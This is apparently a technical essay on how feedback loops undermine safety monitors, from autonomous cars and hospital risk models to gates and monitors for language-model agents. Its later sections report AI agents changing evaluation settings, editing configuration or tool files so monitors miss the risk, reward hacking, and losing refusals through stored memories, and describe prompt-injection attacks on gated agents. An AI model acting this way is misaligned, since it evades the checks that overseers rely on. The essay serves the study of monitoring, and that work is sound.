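where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of N. For α = 10% and δ = 5%, a decision with one adjustable number needs 29 cases, one with two needs 46, and one with ten needs about 150.

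This guarantee applies to the environment that the previous decision produced. Zhu and Han prove that the decisions converge to one that is safe in its own environment if each round shrinks the distance between any two decisions and the number of cases grows slowly. The first condition holds when the environment responds weakly to decisions and the objective is strongly convex. The decisions deployed before convergence have no such guarantee.

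A margin is easy to add. Zhu and Han's constant L_P limits how fast the probability of a violation can change, so once the environment has reacted, a new decision violates the requirement with probability at most α + L_P · (size of the step). To stay below α in every round, an operator can aim for a lower rate and limit the size of the steps, much as Li and colleagues do.

Zhu and Han apply the method to a guardrail, a classifier that blocks attempts to trick a chatbot into giving forbidden answers. Attackers changed their prompts in response to each new classifier until the classifier and the prompts reached a stable equilibrium. In a real deployment, attackers could exploit every version of the guardrail used before that point.

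### One margin for every policy

Engineers could avoid the loop by choosing a single margin wide enough for every policy the car may use, and keeping it. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this kind of worst-case control "overly conservative", but their own method starts from such a margin. Anyone who can start the iteration could therefore keep the starting margin, and has to decide whether a narrower one is worth the extra assumptions.

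In the pedestrian simulation, the car pushes the pedestrian by at most one unit per second and a run lasts five seconds, so the car can displace the pedestrian by at most five units. A worst-case margin based on that limit would be more than six times as wide as the 0.78 units that the iteration reached. In the simulation of a quadcopter with five neighbours, narrowing the margin raised the progress score by two thirds.

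On the other hand, the five-unit limit needs no estimate of κ and no recalibration. It depends only on an assumed maximum speed, so it stays valid however people's habits change, as long as nobody moves faster than that. This may suit a delivery robot that has time to wait, but it suits a car on a busy street poorly, because with a five-metre margin the car might never find a gap.

There may also be no worst-case margin, as in the sign-reversal example when nothing limits the control action. A very wide margin can make the trip pointless, as it did for the quadcopter that avoided its course.

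Engineers can combine the two approaches by keeping the worst-case margin as a fallback and letting the iteration narrow it only where they have good evidence about κ. If coverage in a later batch is lower than expected, the car can return to the worst-case margin at once, without an allowance for the change, because that margin is valid for any policy.

### If the sensitivity is higher than assumed

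All these guarantees except the worst-case margin assume a known limit on how strongly the environment responds. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive a formula for ε that traces how a change in the car's actions affects the pedestrian. It multiplies together how far the change moves the car, how strongly the pedestrian reacts to the car's new position, and how much the pedestrian's displacement can grow from one step to the next. Because of the last factor, ε grows exponentially with the length of the run.

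For the simulated pedestrian, even if we count only positions at least 0.8 units from the car, the formula gives these values:

| Length of run | ε |
|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds | 13 |
| 5 seconds | 190 |
| 10 seconds | 15,000 |

According to the middle row, changing the car's speed by one unit per second could move the pedestrian 190 units in five seconds, although the push can't move them more than five units. With an ε of 190, κ would be below 1 only if an extra unit of margin changed the car's speed by about 0.005 units per second or less.

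Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating both factors from data instead, by trying a range of margins and taking the steepest changes observed. The chance that the estimate is too low then adds to the method's failure probability. L is easy to estimate because the planner can run on a computer. Estimating ε requires running the policies among people, including those with narrow margins that the method is supposed to certify before they are run. A simulator avoids this danger, but its estimate is reliable only if its pedestrians react like real ones.

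Real recordings also never contain the same pedestrian with the same intentions under two policies. Engineers can compare one crowd with another, but the comparison gives only the smallest movement that could explain the difference. If half the pedestrians step forward a metre and half step back a metre, the two crowds may look identical.

A pedestrian's decision to cross or wait is even harder to handle. If a car approaches very slightly faster, a pedestrian may wait instead of crossing, which changes their position by several metres, so no finite ε limits the movement of every path. The assumption of Li and colleagues is better suited to such decisions because it concerns the distribution of losses across the population. Each of their simulated borrowers either gets under the cut-off or doesn't, but moving the cut-off slightly affects only those near it.

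Slow changes in habit cause a different problem. The pedestrians in the model of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues follow a fixed reaction rule, so ε covers a person stepping away from a nearby car but not pedestrians across a city gradually learning that cars yield. A κ measured within single crossings could fit years of data and still leave out most of the pedestrians' eventual response.

If κ is underestimated, the margin can fall short by the error in κ times the size of the step. In the quadcopter simulation, if the true κ had been 0.9 instead of 0.6, the first new policy could have needed a margin of 1.31 + 0.9 × 4.18 = 5.07 metres, but it would have had only 3.82. For the lender with an ε of 1.38 and a τ of 0.5, a step of 0.1 could raise the risk to 38.8%, above the limit of 30%.

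Smaller steps therefore protect against a wrong κ. If the quadcopter's margin had gone from 8 metres to 6, it would have been wide enough for any κ up to about 2.3. The first step needs the most caution, because it is usually the largest and the engineers have the least experience at that point of how the environment responds.

Each new batch also lets the engineers check their κ. If the change in q divided by the change in the margin is clearly larger than κ, then κ was too low. But they can check this only after the car has driven a whole round with the narrower margin, and a low result shows only that the response was weak between those two margins.

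## How feedback hides risk from the monitor

Months of driving with a narrow margin and no recorded harm may not show that a car's margin is sound. Even if nobody reacted to the car, showing that would take a lot of data. If 0.3% of trips ended in harm, there would be a 5% chance of recording none in 1,000 trips. When people react or a filter intervenes, more data may not help. Concluding that the margin is sound assumes that dangerous situations appear in the records, that a monitor which does damage also loses accuracy, and that the recorded trips test the margin, but feedback can make each of these assumptions false.

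### Interventions erase evidence

Suppose a monitor watches 1,000 episodes, 100 of which would end in harm without intervention. The monitor flags 80 of these and raises no false alarms. A safety filter then prevents the harm in all 80, while the other 20 end in harm.

| | Episodes | Dangerous without intervention | Recorded harms | Recorded harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0% |
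| Not flagged | 920 | 20 | 20 | 2.2% |

Engineers who refit the monitor on recorded outcomes will find that flagged episodes are the safest. Every alarm looks false, so the refitted monitor stops raising it, and 100 harms occur over the next 1,000 episodes. Those harms would restore the alarm at the following refit, as in the earlier example of the alternating alarm.

An intervention that sometimes fails leaves some evidence of the risk, but the more harm it prevents, the more the records understate that risk. If the filter prevents 90% of the harm, 8 of the 80 flagged episodes still end badly, and the refitted monitor estimates their risk at 10% instead of 100%. If the filter prevents 97.8%, flagged episodes look exactly as risky as the rest.

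Recording which episodes the filter interrupted keeps engineers from mistaking episodes where it prevented harm for ones that were safe on their own. But the record doesn't show what would have happened without the interruptions, because the filter intervened every time the alarm sounded. The data therefore violate positivity, the statistical requirement that every action have some chance of occurring in every kind of case.

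Hospitals have the same problem. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) discusses TREWS, a system that estimates the risk of septic shock under standard care. TREWS reduced deaths in hospital by making high-risk patients more likely to receive antibiotics. When the antibiotics prevent the predicted shock, a simple accuracy check counts the warning as an error.

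### Predictions that make themselves true

The TREWS warnings are self-defeating because they lead people to prevent the predicted outcomes. A self-fulfilling prediction helps cause the outcome it predicts, so it can do harm while appearing accurate.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) gives a hypothetical example. A medical centre wants to give fewer end-stage cancer patients palliative radiotherapy, which has side effects. It decides to treat only patients with a good chance of surviving six months, as predicted by a model from the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they no longer get the therapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

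To see what happens to the model's accuracy, take 100 patients with each kind of tumour and these constructed survival rates:

| | Slow-growing | Fast-growing |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 60% | 40% |
| Only slow-growing tumours treated | 60% | 20% |

The usual measure of discrimination, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, even though 20 more patients die within six months. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. In their numerical experiments, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared under ordinary assumptions about treatment effects, sometimes with AUC gains above 0.1.

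A change in AUC can therefore mean opposite things. Suppose a monitor triggers an intervention in high-risk cases, and risk depends on a single yes-or-no feature. The meaning then depends on what the operator did before:

| Before deployment | AUC afterwards | Effect of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Never intervened | Falls | Less harm |
| Never intervened | Rises | More harm |
| Always intervened | Falls | More harm |
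| Always intervened | Rises | Less harm |

The same fall in AUC is a good sign if a company adds a braking filter to cars that had none, but a bad sign if its cars used to slow at every crossing and now slow only after an alarm.

Calibration reveals the harm more readily, at least at first. The model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% now survive, so the error is visible. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changed no treatments, or changed them only where treatment has no effect. In their setting, lasting calibration therefore indicates a useless model rather than a harmful one.

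After the next refit, the model predicts 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, and the centre still withholds treatment, so 20% survive. The model is now perfectly calibrated and performatively stable, but for every 100 of these patients, 20 more die within six months than would with treatment. The new data can't show this because they include no treated patients with such tumours.

Similarly, a car could brake hard because its monitor predicts a near miss, causing the driver behind to nearly hit it. The log then records a near miss after the alarm, so the alarm looks justified. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) cites earlier work on retraining in such loops, which found that a model's false positive rate rises when people rely too heavily on it and it later trains on the results.

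### When a quiet system stops being informative

Even if nobody acts on a prediction, a system that runs smoothly may produce little useful data. Engineers encountered this problem in adaptive control, where a controller keeps estimating a system's parameters while controlling it. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) distinguishes the performance error, the gap between predicted and measured output, from the learning error, the gap between the estimated and true parameters. Only the performance error can be measured, and it can be zero while the learning error is large.

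Take an automated truck that is x centimetres from the centre of its lane. After each time step its new position is

x_next = a·x + b·u

where u is the steering correction. Suppose the true values are a = 1.5 and b = 1, so that without steering any deviation grows by half at each step. The controller sets u = −x, and the deviation halves instead.

Engineers can learn only that x_next = 0.5x from the logs. This fits the true values, but it also fits a = 0.5 and b = 0, which describe a truck that returns to the centre by itself and whose steering has no effect. More trips with the same controller can't separate the two explanations. If engineers switched the steering off, a truck with the true values would go from 1 cm off centre to 58 cm within ten steps, while the other truck would be almost exactly in the centre.

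The persistent excitation condition rules out this ambiguity by requiring the measured signals to keep varying in every direction. Formally, let w be the vector of measured signals, here (x, u). There must be a fixed window length and a positive constant such that, for every unit vector v, the integral of (v·w)² over any time window of that length is at least that constant. The truck fails this test because x + u is always zero. In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) warns more generally that an identified model is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, so switching to a controller that the model recommends may make the system unstable.

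### Bursting

*Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) showed that several widely known estimation algorithms can make a system's signals suddenly swell and then subside. These bursts can follow long quiet periods in which the controller appears to work well.

We can reproduce one with the truck. This time the controller knows that b = 1 but has to estimate a. It sets u = −â·x, where â is its current estimate, and after each step it updates

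â ← â + η · x · (prediction error)

with η = 0.001 when x is in centimetres. The truck gradually wears ruts into its road, and the ruts pull it back to the centre after small deviations. Gusts of wind still push it about 1 cm off line. Over thousands of steps â sinks from 1.5 to 0, because in the ruts a deviation disappears without any steering. The truck stays in its lane throughout, and the controller has almost stopped steering.

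Then the ruts end, and a is 1.5 again. Starting from a 1 cm deviation, and ignoring further gusts, the truck moves as follows:

| Steps after the ruts end | Deviation | Estimate â |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 cm | 0.00 |
| 4 | 5 cm | 0.03 |
| 8 | 17 cm | 0.54 |
| 10 | 11 cm | 1.01 |
| 13 | 1 cm | 1.09 |

The large deviations finally provide informative data, so the estimate improves and the truck steadies. If the safety limit was 10 cm, the truck exceeded it for five steps after thousands without a violation. The estimate could drift down again on a new stretch of ruts.

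*Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) simulates the same mechanism. For 85 time units the system received only a weak input, while a small disturbance pulled its output back towards zero. The controller's feedback gain drifted from the correct value of −1 towards +4, which worked as long as the disturbance lasted. When the disturbance stopped and the input grew, the loop was unstable and the output burst. The bursts recurred as the simulation alternated between the two conditions.

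Tsakalis also proves that, for a wide class of algorithms, bursts can occur no matter how small the disturbance is. Their worst-case size depends on the range of parameter values the algorithm allows, not on the disturbance. When the disturbance is weaker, a burst just requires a quieter input and a longer drift.

One remedy is a dead zone, which stops the algorithm from learning when the error is small enough to be noise. In the simulation, this greatly reduced the bursts but increased the tracking error the rest of the time. Another remedy is to record which parameter values are consistent with all past measurements and a known noise limit, and confine the estimate to those values. This suppressed later bursts with less loss of accuracy, though the first burst still happened.

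Both remedies depend on the true parameters staying fixed. If they drift during a quiet period, the estimator can't detect the change, and Tsakalis shows that even a dead zone can't prevent large errors when the input picks up again. This harder case can arise when a monitor operates around people, because their habits may change while every trip looks normal.

### Monitoring the patients nobody treated

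Feng and colleagues explain why a hospital can get false alarms if it checks its risk model only on untreated patients to keep treatment from affecting the results. Clinicians mostly treat patients the model rates as high-risk, so the untreated group contains few of them, and the number varies with how much clinicians trust the model.

Suppose a model labels 800 patients low-risk and 200 high-risk. Without treatment, 5% of the low-risk patients would develop shock and 40% of the high-risk patients would not, so those labels are wrong. If clinicians treat 90% of the high-risk patients and none of the low-risk ones, the error rate among untreated patients is 5.9%. If clinicians lose trust in the model and treat only half of the high-risk patients, the rate rises to 8.9%. A monitor that tracks this overall rate may sound an alarm even though the model hasn't changed.

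Feng and colleagues propose checking outcomes separately at each level of predicted risk. In this example, the rates of 5% and 60% stay the same whatever the clinicians do. The approach works under either of two assumptions. Under the first, conditional exchangeability, patients with the same predicted risk would on average do equally well without treatment, whether or not they receive it. The comparison can also account for other recorded factors. Under the second, clinicians may use information missing from the records, but the resulting bias stays constant over time and so cancels out when we look for changes.

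Their test is a version of the CUSUM, or cumulative sum, chart from industrial quality control:

1. Use an initial group of patients to estimate how outcomes relate to predicted risk.
2. For each later untreated patient, compute a score that measures how far the outcome departs from this relation. In the simplest case, it is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the expected probability.
3. Add up the scores from every possible starting point to the present, and take the largest total in absolute value.
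4. Sound an alarm if this total exceeds a limit, which comes from simulating many sequences of outcomes in which nothing has changed.

If the expected risk is 20% but the true risk has risen to 40%, 50 such patients add about 10 to the total. If the risk had not changed, the total for those 50 would lie within 5.5 of zero about 95% of the time. The limit must be somewhat higher than 5.5 because the test checks repeatedly for a change. The relation in step 1 is re-estimated as data arrive, but each patient's score uses only earlier patients, so the simulated limits can account for the uncertainty in that estimate.

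In simulations, the test's false alarm rate stayed close to the 10% target when the initial group was large enough, but exceeded it when the group was small. When the model deteriorated most among high-risk patients, the test took longer to detect it if clinicians trusted the model more. A rival method that weighted each untreated patient by the inverse of their probability of going untreated did much worse, and never detected the deterioration under high trust. When the model deteriorated among both the highest-risk and the lowest-risk patients, trust made little difference, because clinicians left plenty of low-risk patients untreated.

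The second assumption can fail just as the model deteriorates. If clinicians start relying more on their own judgement at that point, the two changes can partly cancel each other out in the data. In a simulation of this case, the probability of detection dropped by 30%.

Feng and colleagues also applied the test to a model that predicts nausea after surgery, using data on 2,434 patients. Monitoring began in December 2019, and the test raised an alarm in late 2020. The hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, and the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, so the model's performance could plausibly have deteriorated. But the researchers had allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm, and they assumed conditional exchangeability, which they could not verify.

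An automatic safety filter is the extreme case of high trust. If it overrides every flagged action, we never observe what happens when a flagged action goes ahead. The test can still find new dangers among unflagged actions, but no statistical adjustment can show whether the flagged ones have become more or less dangerous.

### Getting the evidence back

The easiest remedy is to record more. A log can include the monitor's score, the action the car had planned, and whether the filter replaced it. Engineers can also run a new monitor silently beside the old one and log what it would have done. This shows them the outcome without intervention when only the new monitor would have intervened, but that outcome is still missing whenever the old one intervened.

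Researchers try to fill the gap with causal models, which predict what would happen under each possible action. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) treats the periods before and after deployment as two linked environments and studies how to carry information from one to the other. *Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) derives conditions under which digital platforms can estimate the effects of their actions without randomising them. These methods rely on assumptions about cause and effect that may be impossible to confirm from the logs alone. For example, simulating the car without its emergency braking requires a model of how the pedestrian would have reacted.

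Small probing actions can supply some of the missing data. If the truck's engineers briefly weaken the steering from u = −x to u = −0.8x, the deviation shrinks to 70% of its previous size at each step instead of 50%. Together, the two results give b = 1 and a = 1.5. However, deviations last a little longer during the probe, and in noisy conditions a small probe needs many repetitions, roughly four times as many if its size is halved.

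A probe can also be too small to be useful, no matter how often it is repeated. In the ruts, small steering changes would only reinforce the estimate that a is 0, because the ruts correct every small deviation. The truck would have to climb out of the ruts to reveal the true value of a. Small probes may also fail with pedestrians who tolerate small changes in a car's speed but react sharply to a large one.

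Randomised non-intervention gives the most direct evidence. In the example with 1,000 episodes, the filter could ignore a random tenth of the alarms. About eight flagged episodes would then end in harm. Counting each of them ten times gives the correct estimate of 80 dangerous flagged episodes, so the engineers would keep the alarm.

When the effect is less extreme, the experiment has to be larger. Gower-Winter and Krempl study a test that assigns predictions at random, before anyone deploys a model, and compares the outcomes. If harm has probability p₀ under one prediction and p₁ under the other, they estimate the number of cases needed in each group as

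N = 3.84 · [2(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)²] / [2(p₀ − p₁)²]

for a 5% false alarm rate. We can apply the formula to an intervention that prevents four fifths of the harm:

| Harm without intervention | Harm with intervention | Cases per group | Expected harms in the group without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 140 | 7 |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 1,440 | 7 |
| 0.05% | 0.01% | 14,400 | 7 |

When harm is rarer, the experiment needs more cases but harms about the same number of people. At these sizes, it would detect the effect only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% requires roughly twice as many cases and causes twice as much harm. If the two probabilities are nearly equal, even 10,000 cases per group can be too few. The test also assumes that the effect is the same for everyone, so it could miss an intervention that helps some people and harms others.

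Randomising doesn't always speed up detection either. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) simulated a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, where clinicians can schedule an early follow-up appointment. Randomising who got a follow-up sped up detection when the model deteriorated for patients who had one, because it put more patients in that group. It slowed detection when the model deteriorated for patients without one, because ordinary practice already produced more data on them. Among the methods that allowed for clinicians' reactions, a check for overconfident predictions detected changes fastest, with or without randomisation, and it needed no weighting.

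Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial to learn whether a monitor does more good than harm. In such a trial, researchers give the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. A car company with enough cities and time could randomise by city, which would also capture habits that spread among pedestrians.

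### The objection to withholding protection

An operator who ignores an alarm at random to collect data chooses not to intervene despite believing that someone may be in danger. This is much worse than an ordinary missed danger, because the operator could have helped.

The best reply is that when nobody knows whether the intervention helps, people in the group without it are not losing a known benefit. Hard braking may cause as many collisions from behind as it prevents in front, and in the radiotherapy example the model's advice caused the harm. This reply weakens as evidence accumulates, so the experiment should shift cases towards the better option and stop once the answer is clear.

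Another reply is that ignorance also harms people. In our example, ignoring a tenth of the alarms caused eight harms, whereas dropping the alarm caused 80 more harms than keeping it. But the engineers could have avoided those 80 without an experiment by not treating prevented harms as evidence of safety. The comparison justifies an experiment only if the engineers face a real decision that they can't settle with evidence gathered in a less harmful way.

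Operators can also choose less harmful experiments. They can randomise extra interventions in unflagged cases instead of withholding them in flagged ones, although they learn little about the flagged cases this way. They can limit ignored alarms to cases where the likely harm is mild and reversible, such as nausea but not septic shock. Hospitals can also ask patients for consent, which a car company can't get from every pedestrian.

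These replies rarely seem strong enough when the harm could be fatal. An experiment that kills about seven people to confirm that a filter works is hard to defend when the operator can leave the filter on. Test tracks with dummies and simulators can answer only part of the question, so the operator may have to keep a wide margin without ever learning whether a narrower one would have been safe.

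## Software agents that alter the systems they work in

The cars and trucks in the earlier examples changed their surroundings as a side effect, but language-model agents often do so as part of their task. An agent's language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) picks an action, such as running a command, reads the result and picks the next action. The agent may write files, change settings, save notes for later or message other agents. Any of these can affect what it or another agent does later by becoming input to a later step. OpenAI reported that in July 2026 some of its agents changed evaluation settings on the company's own research computers.

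These changes can outlast the run that made them. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) points out that clearing the message history of an agent that has gone wrong doesn't bring back money the agent has sent or messages it has deleted.

### A changed time limit

Consider again the agent that raises a time limit in a configuration file from 30 seconds to 300. Suppose that agents at a company sometimes start a large update on a live database. Under the old limit most of these updates time out, the database undoes them, and the agent does the work in small batches, which never cause damage. One in five of the large updates that finish damages some records. These numbers are constructed:

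| Outcome of a large update | 30-second limit | 300-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Times out | 90% | 5% |
| Finishes correctly | 8% | 76% |
| Finishes and damages records | 2% | 19% |
| Chance of staying safe | 98% | 81% |

A monitor that learned these frequencies under the old limit will still output 98% after the edit, although the true figure is now 81%. An alarm set to sound below 90% will therefore not sound. Nobody thought to monitor the time limit because it wasn't meant as a safety measure. Because the agents share the file, the edit raises the risk for all of them, including those that did nothing unusual.

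### ProbGuard

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor that works from such frequencies:

1. Engineers list yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. Each possible combination of answers is an abstract state.
2. They record past runs and count how often each abstract state follows each other one. In one example, the robot turned on the stove in 31 of the 184 steps that began with the stove off and the robot in the kitchen, or about 17%. A smoothing rule adds one to the count of every possible transition, so that an event missing from the records doesn't get a probability of zero.
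3. The frequencies define a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. A model checker computes the probability of never reaching an unsafe state from each starting state.
4. During operation, the monitor looks up the current state and intervenes if its probability of staying safe is below a threshold. It can stop the agent, or add a warning to the agent's prompt and let it choose again.

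The researchers first tested the monitor on a driving simulator whose software isn't a language model, with 30 recorded runs per scenario. The monitor gave a warning before the violation in all seven test scenarios. At a threshold of 30%, the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, with no false alarms on safe runs. At 70%, the longest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but every safe run also triggered a false alarm, so the warnings couldn't distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones.

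They then tested a household agent that runs on the language model GPT-4o-mini:

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Add a warning | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the 90% threshold prevented nearly all unsafe outcomes, but mostly because it kept the agent from completing its tasks. Warnings were a better compromise. They cut unsafe outcomes by about two thirds and kept four fifths of the completed tasks.

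ProbGuard's statistical guarantee limits the error in the predicted probability. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that keeping this error within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires 530 to about 100,000 runs for the household models. A weaker version of the guarantee requires 185 to 1,016 runs for the driving models. The experiments used 30 runs each, which is too few for the guarantee to apply, but they show that the monitor can be useful.

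Even with enough runs, the guarantee assumes that future runs follow the same Markov chain as past ones, and that the abstract state includes everything about the past that affects the future. It therefore no longer applies after the edit to the time limit.

Engineers could add "the time limit is above 60 seconds" to the list of facts, so that the new setting becomes a separate state. If that state has no recorded runs, smoothing gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third. The chance of staying safe is then 67%, and the monitor intervenes. This is sensibly cautious, but it works only for settings the engineers have listed.

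Long runs also magnify the effect of small changes in the dynamics. Suppose the chance of entering an unsafe state rises from one in 100,000 per step to two in 100,000. Thirty short recordings would rarely reveal this change, but over 10,000 steps, about 17 minutes in the driving simulator, it raises the risk from 9.5% to 18%.

### When the warning changes the agent

ProbGuard's warnings also change the transition frequencies. It estimates its probabilities from recordings made before deployment and doesn't update them. If warned agents turn off the stove more often, these probabilities overstate the risk in the monitored system. Refitting on monitored runs would correct this but could stop the warnings, because the interventions prevent the dangerous outcomes that would show the warnings are needed.

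How an agent responds to a warning is hard to predict. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four recent models predictions of the results of their planned actions. In office-style computer tasks, the agents changed the planned action after 88% to 95% of the predictions they asked for, but the models' safety scores changed by only −3.4 to +2.6 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

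Letting the predictions block actions worked better in these tasks, raising the safety scores of all four models by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but it used about six times as many tokens. In simulated household tasks, however, blocking reduced the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety for three of the four models. Safety gains could also persist when the researchers corrupted the content of the predictions. A fall in violations after engineers deploy a predictive monitor is therefore weak evidence that its predictions are right, because the interruption alone may make the agent more careful.

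### What a gate can enforce before an action

Some guarantees don't depend on predicting what the agent will do. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) studies gates that inspect each proposed tool call and allow, block or replace it before it takes effect. For example, if no recipient may get more than $1,000 a day, the gate keeps a running total for each recipient and blocks any transfer that would exceed the cap.

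Ray proves that a gate can enforce a rule perfectly, without ever interfering with a compliant run, only if every violation becomes definite at some particular step and the gate has enough memory to recognise that step. The transfer cap meets both conditions. The rule "a confirmation must eventually follow every payment" fails the first, because it is never too late to confirm. The gate must therefore either allow a payment that the agent may never confirm or block one that the agent might have confirmed.

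This guarantee holds even if the dynamics change, because the proof covers every possible sequence of proposals, including those that react to earlier blocks. But the gate must observe every transfer and have accurate information, including its totals and clock. An agent that could edit the file holding the cap could send any amount without triggering a block, so engineers have to prevent it from editing such files. They could also use a gate to stop agents from raising the database time limit, if they realised beforehand that the limit mattered.

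Other rules require judgement, such as "never email personal data to outsiders". For these, the gate uses a classifier to score how likely each action is to break the rule. Ray sets the blocking threshold by conformal calibration on known violations, much as in the flight-test alarm. To keep the risk of a ten-step run below 5%, the basic method allows a miss rate of 0.5% per step. This requires at least 199 example violations. If there are fewer, the gate blocks every action. In a test with only 35 violations and a 5% limit on misses for single actions, the method blocked every action for all 23 classifiers.

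The calibrated guarantee requires future violations to be exchangeable with the examples. It can fail if a blocked agent retries in a way that the classifier is less likely to detect.

### What logs without a gate cannot show

To work out how much a gate will interfere with useful work, engineers need to know what the agent does after the gate blocks an action. Ray proves with a two-step example that they can't learn this from logs recorded without a gate.

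Suppose 20% of first proposals break a rule and the classifier gives every proposal the same score. In both system A and system B, the second proposal is always harmless if the gate allows the first. After a block, the second proposal is still harmless in system A, but in system B half of the second proposals are new violations. Without a gate nothing gets blocked, so the two systems produce identical logs.

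An operator who wants no violations must block every first proposal in both systems, because the scores don't help. In system A the gate can allow the second proposal, so it blocks 0.8 harmless proposals per run on average. In system B it must block the second one too, which brings the average to 1.3. The average number of harmless proposals that must be blocked to prevent all violations is unidentifiable from ungated logs, meaning that no amount of such data can determine it, even if the classifier's error rate is known.

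Ray also tested gates on a small language-model agent whose tool results sometimes contained instructions planted by an attacker. Without a gate, 45 of 949 attacks succeeded. One gate cut this to 4, but it blocked 78% of all tool calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. A lighter gate blocked 12% of calls and let 30 attacks succeed.

Another test ran the same 389 cases with and without each gate. With the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only in the ungated run and 5 only in the gated one. For the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking can steer an agent into a different failure. This is plausible, but some of those attacks may have succeeded by chance. The ungated runs had 45 successful attacks the first time and 38 the second, so outcomes varied even without a gate.

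If engineers know how the agent responds to each block, they can compute the best possible gate. In Ray's example, an agent whose first proposal was blocked makes a second one. The second proposal always gets the same score, but it is a violation 60% of the time if the first looked dangerous and 2% of the time if it didn't. At a 5% risk limit, the best gate that stores the first score blocks 0.55 compliant proposals per run, compared with 0.86 for the best gate that uses only the current score and step. Both figures depend on the assumed responses, so engineers must measure the agent's actual responses with a gate in place and repeat the measurements when the agent or its environment changes.

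### Bounding the risk of the run so far

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) computes risk from the steps an agent has actually taken, without a model of what it usually does. Suppose an agent removes sensitive data from file A, joins the result with file B and tries to email the combined data to an outside company. There is a 90% chance that file A is sensitive and a 20% chance that file B is, and the removal tool fails 10% of the time.

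If these events are independent, A leaks with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, and the total risk is 9% + 20% − 1.8% = 27.2%. But the tool might fail only on sensitive files, which raises the risk from A to 10%. The leak from A might also occur only when B is harmless, so that the two risks add up to 30%, the highest total any correlation can give. An operator who blocks emails at a risk of 30% or more would block this one using the worst-case calculation, but allow it if they assumed independence.

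The exact worst case takes too long to compute for a complicated run, because the number of combinations doubles with every uncertain fact. The method therefore uses only the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts. The resulting bound may be too high but is never too low. On 197 recorded sequences of terminal commands with a 20% risk limit, the method flagged every case that the exact calculation put over the limit, with no false alarms. Random sampling that assumed independence caught 60% of those cases. The input probabilities were randomly generated, so the experiment tests the calculation, not how often real data would leak.

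The bound applies to whatever sequence of steps the agent chooses, so it still holds if the agent's policy changes, but not if the tools' behavior changes. If an agent edits the removal tool's settings so that the tool fails 60% of the time, the worst-case risk becomes 80%, while the monitor still computes 30%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers can't influence the tools' failure rates. They also note that agents often write their own scripts, which nobody can model in advance.

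Long runs are another difficulty. If an agent merges 20 files and each has a 5% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case bound on the chance that the result is sensitive reaches 100%, compared with 64% if the files' sensitivities are independent. A gate that uses the bound would then block every attempt to share the result.

### Agents that rewrite their own memory and tools

An agent's outputs can also change its policy. In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced the term in-context reward hacking for a loop in which a language model's outputs affect the world, those effects return to the model as input, and the model pursues its stated goal in ways that cause harmful side effects. In one of their examples, an agent trying to get more engagement on social media made its posts more toxic, even though the model's parameters stayed the same.

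Later studies measured what happens when agents store lessons from past tasks. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a coding agent collect strategies from ordinary programming tasks for three rounds. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions raised the rate to 66.9%.

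An agent's safety can decline suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, the agent's safety was stable for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and stored the experience. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, because it had learned to offer refunds in exchange for good ratings. Each check used only ten test questions, so the exact timing is uncertain. But a monitor calibrated on the first 50 rounds would have had no examples of the new behaviour.

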